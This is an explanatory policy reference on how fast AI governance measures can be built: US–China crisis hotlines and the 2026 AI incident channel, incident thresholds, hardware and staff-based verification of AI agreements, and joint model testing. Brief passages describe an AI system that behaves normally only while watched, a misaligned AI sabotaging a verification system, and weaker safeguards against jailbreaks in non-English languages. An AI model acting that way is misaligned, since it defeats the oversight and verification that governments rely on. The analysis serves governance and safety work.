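During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington were slow to arrive. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a long letter that offered a way out, and the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and translate it. Before they had answered, a second, tougher message arrived. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled handing his coded cables to a telegraph company's bicycle messenger. Both leaders knew by then that the Soviet Union had put its missiles in Cuba, so a faster line would have removed one of the main delays.

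American and Soviet negotiators signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963. The engineering took the summer, and the line began working on 30 August, 71 days after the signing and about ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, had campaigned for a direct line since 1960, so the crisis seems to have shortened the time needed to reach political agreement.

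The line carried typed messages because leaders thought speech was easier to misunderstand. An annex to the agreement listed the equipment at each end, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier. Operators were on duty day and night.

A hotline message from June 1967 resembles those an AI incident channel would have to carry. During the Six-Day War, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were going only to investigate, since the Soviet Union might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. The message worked without an agreed definition of an incident because Johnson could see how the flight would look from Moscow.

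The hotline was eight years old before the two governments took on a formal duty to report incidents. In September 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The precedent supports the claim that governments can build a line within months, but it also suggests that they can take years to agree on what they must report over it.

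### Lines that went unanswered

In 1998 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a direct line between their presidents. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan on 1 April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who didn't answer. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained in 2021 that such lines rang in empty rooms. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

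These failures had little to do with technology. American officials tend to see crisis lines as most valuable when relations are worst. Western analysts often say that Beijing instead treats military contact as something to withdraw in protest, and that it fears a reliable line would encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast.

Regular meetings are vulnerable in the same way. The US and Chinese militaries have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea and in the air, but the meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A 20-month gap could span an entire fast takeoff and the preparations for it.

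US-China relations were better in late 2026. A joint working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the maritime talks took place in Shanghai later that month (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). But experts cited by BOL News question how well the existing military channel would work in a fast-moving crisis.

The timing model in the previous section assumes that a finished measure works. For a hotline, the model's result should also be multiplied by the chance that somebody answers. If that chance is two in three, the hotline loses a third of its expected value, however quickly messages travel. The chance is likely to be lowest when the line is most needed, because a sudden American or Chinese lead in AI would give the two governments good reason to distrust each other.

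### The US–China AI incident channel

China and the United States held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials from both countries discussed AI during trade consultations that September, a few days before the next summit (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

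That summit, in Washington, produced the incident channel. The White House announced it on 25 September and the Chinese government confirmed it a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical:

| | White House text | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Forum for talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
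| Its subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence, and that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it. The two texts therefore probably refer to the same incidents. But many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. An official who read the American wording that way would conclude that the channel covered nothing that exists yet, so the definition is worth settling before an emergency.

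The texts omit most of the details needed to operate the channel. According to EconoTimes, public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The 1963 agreement, by contrast, specified the equipment and cable route when it was signed.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a slightly fuller account on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said Washington and Beijing had agreed on a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a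 misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list testing or human control as topics.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that there was no major breakthrough and that the US government had not yet published its own account. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On the same day, Trump told the wider summit that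 he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Bessent reported the most specific result on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement goes further than the principle that Xi and President Biden endorsed in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it.

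The presidents discussed AI in November, but it is unclear whether their conversation was the promised session of the dialogue. The Straits Times and VOA reports on the summit mention no separate session, no decision on staffing or thresholds, and no incident line in operation. To match the 71 days it took to set up the 1963 hotline, the channel would have to be working by 5 December 2026. The next occasion for the leaders to discuss it is the G20 summit in Miami, also in December.

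Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also expected no breakthrough in November, but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

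### What counts as an incident

Officials in both governments need a threshold for deciding whether to send a warning. Triolo suggests a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that closes a hospital. Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says both leaders should be told quickly of anything affecting nuclear command systems. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

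These proposals would have treated the incidents of 2026 differently. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test if it crossed between the United States and China, but it might fail a test based on serious harm. The Medicare intrusion would not have triggered a US–China alert under Triolo's test, because the portal was Australian. Australia would have needed its own arrangement with the United States, or a channel with more members.

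How low the threshold should be depends on the cost of each type of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an incident is a real emergency, *M* the harm from failing to warn about one, and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, while sending a warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Sending is better when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed emergency would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, officials should send a warning whenever the probability is above 1%. But of a hundred warnings sent at just over 1%, about 99 would be false, and recipients might stop paying attention. That would make each false alarm more harmful than first assumed. The two governments could reduce this problem by grading messages, for example with a routine notice that technical staff exchange every week and an urgent one that wakes a minister.

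A fast takeoff might also happen without any incident. Suppose a company's AI systems make a year's progress in a month without breaking into anything or hurting anyone. None of these triggers would clearly apply, though Sisson's category of unexpected behaviour during research comes close. To cover this case, the governments would need a trigger based on capability, such as an AI system passing a set test of research ability. This would be harder to agree on, because a government would have to tell its rival that it was pulling ahead, and the rival might respond dangerously to the warning.

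### Quick to build, but perhaps too slow to use

Hotlines seem well suited to short timelines because they are quick to build, while verification systems and new institutions usually take longer. If governments can have a hotline working within a year, it will be ready in almost any case where transformative AI is more than a year away.

The argument is right about the hotline itself, but the hotline is only part of a notification system. Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on the threshold. He also thinks the system would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly warns that unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise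 follow-up, endorsement by the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The system can't be ready before its slowest necessary part. Mandatory reporting may be slow in the United States if the administration treats it as one of the rules it opposes.

An abrupt takeoff may also move too fast for people to detect an incident and decide how to respond. The Hugging Face attack was attributed nine days after it began. A similar delay would use up 30% of a 30-day takeoff before any government had done anything, and a delay like the Australian one would outlast the takeoff. Two incidents involving one company are a small sample. People might react faster if they already knew they were in an emergency, or more slowly with many more AI agents to supervise and several alarms at once.

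Some crises would be much faster than any takeoff. Experts in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* say that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. One of them, Jiang, also warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. Either crisis could happen even if takeoff lasted ten years. A gradual takeoff therefore doesn't guarantee that a hotline will be fast enough, though it gives governments more chances to learn from smaller incidents.

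In reply, supporters of hotlines propose three main measures, each of which would shorten a different step. Automatic alerts would go out as soon as monitoring software detected certain events, before anyone had finished investigating. Governments would agree in advance which events require a warning, so that officials would not have to argue about it during the crisis. Drills would prepare the receiving government to act.

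As an invented example, suppose detection takes three days, attribution four days, domestic reporting one, judgement two, delivery one and action four. A hotline makes delivery almost instantaneous. Automatic alerts remove the wait for attribution and domestic reporting, and agreed triggers remove the two days of judgement. Drills halve the time for action.

| Arrangement | Days from incident to effect | Value kept in a 30-day takeoff |
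|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diplomatic messages | 15 | 50% |
| Hotline alone | 14 | 53% |
| Hotline with automatic alerts and agreed triggers | 7 | 77% |
| Hotline with alerts, triggers and drills | 5 | 83% |

In this example, the hotline alone adds three percentage points, while the arrangements around it add thirty. These gains depend on quick detection, since none of the arrangements in the table would help in a 30-day takeoff if detection took 30 days.

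Automatic alerts are the most doubtful of the three. They can report only what the monitoring software recognises, so they would miss a system that behaved normally whenever it was watched. They would also raise more false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. An automatic alert is safest if it can only call people to the line, not start a military or cyber response. It would be dangerous if each side's defensive AI reacted to the other's alerts. Governments may also refuse to give a rival a live feed from their leading companies. A company could instead send the alert to its own government, which would keep some control over what crossed the border but would add a delay.

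Agreed triggers look more promising because governments can argue about what to report in the years before a crisis instead of during it. A government that later discovers an unreported incident also knows that its partner either missed it or broke the agreement. The partner could still claim ignorance, and a trigger doesn't help if the company that detects an incident hides it from its own government. Each step, including the company's report, therefore probably needs a deadline that runs from the first reasonable suspicion, not from the end of the investigation.

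Drills take few resources and could begin before the two governments agree on anything else. The operators of the 1963 line exchanged test messages every hour, so each side would know within an hour if the connection had failed. A drill for AI incidents would have to include the companies and the ministers as well as the operators. It might start with an invented intrusion and time each step, replacing guesses like those in the table with measurements. Drills can't ensure that a government will answer in a real confrontation. But if one side stops answering the drills, the other would still have time to arrange another route, such as a third country that both trust to relay messages.

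## Research on verifying AI agreements

For as long as an agreement to limit AI lasts, each side has to decide whether to believe the other is complying, because either might gain by secretly continuing the work it agreed to limit. Researchers on verification are looking for ways to check compliance without exposing either side's commercial and military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives a precedent from late in the Cold War, when new methods of checking missiles made more agreements possible between the United States and the Soviet Union, including the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

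A verification system for AI has many parts. Some could work within months, while others need chips that nobody has designed yet.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the RAND research institute, divide the task into parts. They consider rules on large-scale computing, by which they mean the use of thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. Companies or governments would first declare, in confidence, which large clusters of chips they own and what they have run on them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

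- The declared work happened as described. If a company claims that a model came from certain code and data, it really did.
- The declared work obeys the rules. An honest declaration can still reveal a forbidden project, so inspectors need to test the declared models, data and code.
- The declared clusters did no other large job.
- There is no undeclared cluster large enough to matter.

If all four are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale. But Baker and colleagues point out that a government intent on cheating would choose the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to detect. The chance of catching it is therefore about as low as the weakest of the four checks allows. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a violation in each of the first three cases and a 30% chance of finding an undeclared cluster. Their overall chance of catching the government is then about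 30%, and improving the other checks to 99% would add almost nothing.

This research concerns technical rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. It doesn't settle whether such a rule prevents the harm that governments worry about, which remains an open question. A rule tied to a fixed amount of computing also covers less as algorithms improve.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

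- Security features in AI chips can restrict a chip to approved basic software and produce a signed record of what it computed. A feature called Confidential Computing also lets one side run a test on the other's secret model while neither sees the other's data.
- Network taps are devices that copy some of the data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors compare the copies with what the declared work should have produced.
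- Analog sensors measure physical quantities, such as the power that chips draw. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing took place. They also repeat random parts of the declared work on machines they trust, to see whether it accounts for the total.
- Whistleblower programmes let employees see in confidence what their employer has declared, and give them regular meetings with inspectors at which they can report a false declaration.
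- Staff interviews may expose a violation through inconsistent answers, even if nobody means to reveal it.
- National intelligence services look for violations by their own methods, with or without the other side's cooperation.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work benefit from the large number of people in an AI project. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini. If each of these three methods had an independent 40% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 78% chance. In practice, strict secrecy would weaken all three at once, so the combined chance would be lower.

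The layers differ in how much preparation they need:

| Layer | What it needs before use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | Little preparation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Little preparation | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Little preparation | Some people lie well |
| Analog sensors | New devices alongside existing chips | Limited precision and unsolved technical problems |
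| Network taps | New devices alongside existing chips; redesigned equipment for the strongest versions | Unsolved technical problems |
| Security features in chips | Some exist already, but strong versions probably need new chips | Doubtful security against a capable state |

Unlike features inside the chip, taps and sensors don't have to be fast at AI work, so their designers can put security first. A flaw in an AI chip's hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding devices to existing chips would be cheaper but still a large industrial job. Precise measurements might need one device for every chip, or millions in total, though governments that accept larger errors could use one for each rack of servers.

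Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and they say it is unclear how well the staff-based layers work.

### Published estimates of readiness

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the most detailed estimates of lead time. Scher and Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, but wrote in their own names. Harack and colleagues, led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, give broader estimates.

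| Measure | Estimated time until ready | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips, with security cameras | Technically possible now | Scher and Thiergart |
| Register of AI chips, their owners and locations | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Separate devices such as network taps | Perhaps several months of focused effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
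| Chips that report their approximate location | 2 to 4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security, in wide use | 2 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Reliable checks on the rules for data-centre computing | A few years; feasible after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The "several months" estimate is for network taps alone, so it does not conflict with the "few years" estimated for the whole task. A tap is a fairly simple device that many factories could make. A complete scheme also needs a neutral data centre where the two sides can run tests on secret material, plus inspection and constant monitoring of all the hardware involved. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how difficult and expensive it would be to install taps on a large scale, or how long it would take.

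Scher and Thiergart assume that governments around the world respond to AI as urgently as the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their figures. Their summary table gives two to five years for the secure processor, but their main discussion gives one to three. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic technical assumptions, for example that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres, but they also assume that governments make a serious effort.

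Both sets of estimates therefore run from the point when governments commit themselves, and leave out the years it may take to get there. If a crash programme had begun in November 2024, the date of Scher and Thiergart's report, secure processors for existing chips might be close to ready by now. No such programme began, so the one to three years they estimated still lie ahead.

Harack and colleagues judge that limits on AI-enabled weapons can be verified to a "very limited" degree today, and still only to a "limited" degree after five years of work. This weakens the case that verification research is equally useful at every level of alignment difficulty, because the prospects are much better for verifying the limits on training that might be needed if alignment is hard than for verifying the military limits that would still matter if it is easy.

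### Money, people and prototypes

Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on secure processors that sit beside AI chips, and another $2–10 million expected from a 2025 announcement for governance mechanisms in hardware. In August 2026 Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimated that the world had spent less than £15 million on technical research into verifying international AI agreements, and that about 15 engineers worked on it full-time. Milton runs Amodo, an engineering company that builds verification tools, and he says that his argument serves its interests. Amodo is seeking public money, so it has reason to make its field look neglected, but the grants that Baker and colleagues counted are of a similar size to his estimate.

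These numbers affect the estimates of lead time. Scher and Thiergart rate a mechanism "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve the necessary innovation in a year. If a mechanism needed the full 200, today's 15 engineers would need more than 13 years, even if they worked on nothing else.

Several groups have nevertheless gone beyond proposals to work with actual equipment. The UK's AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing in a small pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two newer projects. Amodo is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips and rerunning some of the recorded work to see whether the results match. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, a group of experts who try to defeat the system,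 controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

Research on network taps has also become more specific. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash, a short string that fingerprints the data. An auditor can later demand the original data and use the hash to check whether the company has handed over the right material. The auditor's tests would run in a facility that protects the company's secrets.

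In June 2026, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) added a design in which each government repeats the recorded work on computers it trusts, and the two sides then compare results. This could save a lot of time, because Scher and Thiergart thought a data centre trusted by both sides might take years of collaboration, and Cankaya's design would not require the two sides to trust the same machines. The design is still only a proposal, and one of the paper's stated aims is to find out whether researchers in the field agree on the details.

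Most of this work is on checking declared clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* does not cover how to prevent undeclared computing. Better taps on declared clusters will do little for an agreement if inspectors don't know where the other chips are. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres, because fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to trace, and more will be sold untracked each year until there is a register.

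### Proposals for a national verification project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what would make it safer for the US government to take over the development of AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. One of her seven proposals is a dedicated verification project, which would study controls inside AI chips and seek agreement with other countries on standards. She wants the government to keep the option of giving up the race if alignment proves too hard. The project would make that more realistic, since leaders are unlikely to stop if they can't tell whether a rival has stopped too.

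A government will probably take control of AI development only once it thinks AGI is close. If the verification project started only then, it might need three years, which would be too long. It would be safer to start before any decision about centralisation, and the work doesn't depend on that decision.

Milton wants a verification team inside the UK's AI Security Institute. The team would start by reviewing existing pilots and trying to defeat them, which needs no new grants. It would then fund other groups and host joint experiments with companies and foreign governments in 2027. He thinks even £10 million would put Britain in the lead. He also notes that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites between 1988 and 1990 to learn whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. A country could do the same with its data centres before any treaty talks.

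It is less clear that a British team could act as a neutral inspector. Baker and colleagues think governments would trust a third party more easily than a rival, but that it could take longer to set up. China might also see Britain, a close American ally, as part of the American side. A British team would be more useful for developing and testing tools that others could then examine for themselves.

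Some preparation needs hardly any research. Harack et al. and Scher and Thiergart both advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, because governments might never admit foreign inspectors there. A suitable site is easy to choose before construction, but moving a data centre afterwards is very expensive, so this is worth doing now even if a treaty is twenty years away.

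### A timetable for network taps and sensors

Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the tools, then having first-rate red teams attack them, and only then manufacturing them, because the organisations able to do the later work have little time to spare. The timetable below is an illustration made for this reference, and it assumes that governments decide at the start of 2027 to fit taps and sensors to existing data centres. The emergency column uses the slow end of Scher and Thiergart's estimate for devices added to existing chips, which is two years for development and one year for production and installation. The ordinary column is a guess at what a well-funded programme might achieve without a crisis.

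| Stage | Emergency effort | Ordinary effort |
|---|---|---|
| Research and pilots | January 2027 to June 2028 | 2027 to 2030 |
| Red teaming | July to December 2028 | 2031 |
| Manufacture | January to June 2029 | 2032 |
| Installation and mutual inspection | July to December 2029 | 2033 |
| Ready | Start of 2030 | Start of 2034 |

If transformative AI arrives in mid-2028, neither programme will be ready. The emergency effort will have just finished its research and won't have tested the result against serious attackers. Governments would have to rely on intelligence services, whistleblowers, interviews, a chip register and inspectors. Starting manufacture before the red teaming ends would save about six months, which isn't enough, and might fill data centres with faulty devices.

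If transformative AI arrives in mid-2035, both programmes will have finished. With the four-year half-life from the earlier example, and without maintenance, the emergency system would keep 39% of its value and the newer, ordinary system 77%. The emergency programme has the greatest advantage if transformative AI arrives between 2030 and 2034, when only that programme would have anything to install. How much extra money it deserves therefore depends on the probability that transformative AI arrives in those four years.

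For an arrival in mid-2045, the figures fall to 7% and 14%. Whether governments kept renewing the first system would then matter much more than whether it was ready in 2030 or 2034. There would also be time to build strong security into several generations of new chips, so taps and sensors might no longer be the best option.

### What AI labour could speed up

AI systems might do much of the research. They could write and test the software, look for vulnerabilities, and help with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design does what it should. Baker and colleagues note that formal verification takes a great deal of skilled labour, which progress in AI might reduce. They also suggest using AI agents as auditors. An agent could examine a rival's secret model and devise new tests as it went along. Unlike a human inspector, it could then have its memory wiped.

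In the emergency timetable, research and red teaming take 24 months, and manufacture and installation take 12. If AI makes research and red teaming *k* times as fast and changes nothing else, the total in months is

24/*k* + 12.

Doubling the speed of research brings the total down to 24 months, so the system would be ready at the start of 2029. To have it ready by mid-2028, AI would have to make research four times as fast. Even if research were instant, manufacture and installation would still take a year. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is the closest available evidence for *k*, but designing secure hardware may differ from AI research.

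Factories still have to make the taps and sensors, and technicians have to install them in each data centre while representatives of both sides watch. These devices don't need the most advanced chip factories, so there are more manufacturers to choose from. Better AI might plan this work more efficiently, but the work would still require people and machines on site.

Getting a rival to trust a device may take even longer. Chinese officials would have no reason to accept an American tap just because an American AI had found it safe, and the same is true in reverse. Baker and colleagues suggest that all sides use the same simple, open design, watch its manufacture, and take a random sample of devices apart. Each government could also have its own AI examine the design, which would speed up the examination, but the government could then trust the device only as far as it trusted its AI.

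The effect of AI labour therefore depends on alignment difficulty. If alignment is easy, a government can hand much of the examination to its own AI systems. If alignment is hard, it may not know whether their findings are honest, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned AI tasked with securing a verification system might sabotage it instead. Human experts would then have to repeat the most important work, losing much of the time saved.

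More capable AI would also help attackers. Scher and Thiergart cite a RAND classification of cyber threats whose most serious category is roughly a thousand skilled people working for years with up to a billion dollars. They suggest that once AI matches human experts, a state might be able to put the equivalent of 100,000 experts on a single operation. Defenders could use AI too, but they can't replace hardware as quickly as software. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design verification mechanisms now that would withstand superintelligent AI. These mechanisms would therefore be most useful before or early in a takeoff, and in a fast takeoff that period could be very short.

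Automation would weaken the staff-based layers as well. If AI systems take over most of the work at an AI company, fewer people will know enough to report a violation. The staff-based layers are the ones that would be available in 2028, so on a short timeline governments might have to depend on them just as they became less reliable. Some staff would remain, including managers and the people who build and run data centres. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring companies to train the AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, but governments would then need to know that the training had worked.

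### Is the research wasted on short timelines?

Sceptics have a good argument based on the timetable. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, money spent on taps and sensors in 2027 will probably produce some prototypes but no verification system. Even the crudest system needs the other side's consent, which may never come. The few people able to do this work could instead do something that would help whether or not anyone signed a treaty, such as protecting AI models from theft.

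Supporters reply that a crisis may create the political will within weeks, and that governments will then ask what they can check immediately. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that international agreements are unlikely to succeed without credible verification. In a World Economic Forum discussion that Milton quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei similarly said that companies can't slow down because an enforceable agreement with rival countries is so hard to reach. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools.

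Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible "even if it is needed very soon", if governments have the will and allow enough access. An inspector who can walk through a data centre, count the chips and read the code can do much of what a sealed device would do, but the inspected country would give up much more secrecy, which a frightened government might accept for a few months.

How good a crude system has to be depends on what a cheat could win. Let *G* be the gain from a violation that nobody detects in time, *C* the cost of being caught, and *d* the probability of being caught. Cheating doesn't pay if *d* × *C* is greater than (1 − *d*) × *G*, which means

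*d* > *G* / (*G* + *C*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, a little over 50% is enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors need more than 90%.

How much a government could gain by secretly breaking an agreement depends on how hard alignment is, or at least on how hard governments believe it is. A government convinced that nobody could control the resulting AI has little to gain from building it in secret, so crude verification might be enough to reassure both sides. Governments that think alignment is easy will want much better verification before they sign, because a secret project could give one country a lasting lead over every rival. Better verification takes longer to develop, so an emergency agreement in 2028 is more plausible if both sides mainly fear the technology itself than if they mainly fear each other.

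Takeoff speed matters because inspectors have to catch violations in time. The layers that Baker and colleagues describe are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, but the decisive work in a 30-day takeoff could finish sooner. Harack and colleagues note that governments may also want to delay inspections of sensitive work to protect their secrets. A two-month delay would be tolerable in a three-year takeoff but would make the inspection useless in a one-month takeoff. Harack and colleagues answer only "maybe" on whether an agreement to detect and respond to computing emergencies would be verifiable after five years of serious effort.

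Hardware that automatically blocks forbidden work would avoid the delay. But Scher and Thiergart expect the necessary devices to take years, and whoever controlled them could abuse that power.

The sceptics are probably right about a complete technical system on a short timeline, but their argument is much weaker against the parts that take less than a year. A chip register, draft rules for inspectors and a mock inspection of a country's own data centres could all exist by the end of 2027. They would give negotiators something to offer in an emergency, and a later system of taps and sensors would need them anyway. Doing this work first would delay the engineering very little, since people other than the engineers would do most of it.

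## Shared testing and scientific assessment of AI models

An inspector who knows which models a data centre trained still needs to know what those models can do. Several governments run institutes that test advanced AI, exchange methods with each other and sometimes run tests together. Experts from many countries also write a joint report on the evidence. But a test can become outdated within months, and companies may use the most capable models internally long before any outsider sees them.

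### The institutes' network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government announced the new name, and its own role as coordinator, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. China is not a member, though the US–China dialogue may include an exchange of testing methods.

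The network's main product in 2026 is advice on how to test. Members met in Seoul that July and completed their first guide to good practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute. The guide covers how to choose tests that fit a question, how to keep results comparable, and how to get a model to show its full ability. Testers who can't do the last of these can mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one. Members intend to agree next on how to test AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

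Members have also published three joint exercises:

- In a pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B on public sets of maths, reading and general-knowledge questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes explains that the experts met every week and recorded settings such as how much randomness they allowed in the answers, so that they could see how those choices affected the results.
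- An exercise on languages tested two models in ten languages and required more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and that protection against attempts to trick a model out of its rules was weakest.
- An exercise on agents used about 1,500 tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, plus two existing sets of hacking challenges. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the largest that members had run.

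| Exercise | First results | Approximate time from start to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | Up to 2 months |
| Languages | 10 February 2025 | Up to 3 months |
| Agents | 17 July 2025 | Up to 5 months |

The last two durations are estimates, measured from the publication of the previous exercise. The dates come from two 2025 publications by Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. Full reports took longer. The languages report file on Japan AISI's page dates from June 2025, four months after the first results.

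Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no published joint exercise after July 2025, a gap of sixteen months before their paper. By their account, the institutes that led an exercise always ran the models too, while Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran them. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. Up to eight of the ten members could therefore draw on experience of running models in a joint test during an emergency, which is a reasonable reserve if two or three are busy or unwilling.

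The institutes ran the exercises to learn how to test models, not to warn of danger, so they anonymised many of the results and mostly used models that anyone could download. The slow pace of the exercises is therefore weak evidence of how fast the same people could work in a crisis.

### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio as its chair. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

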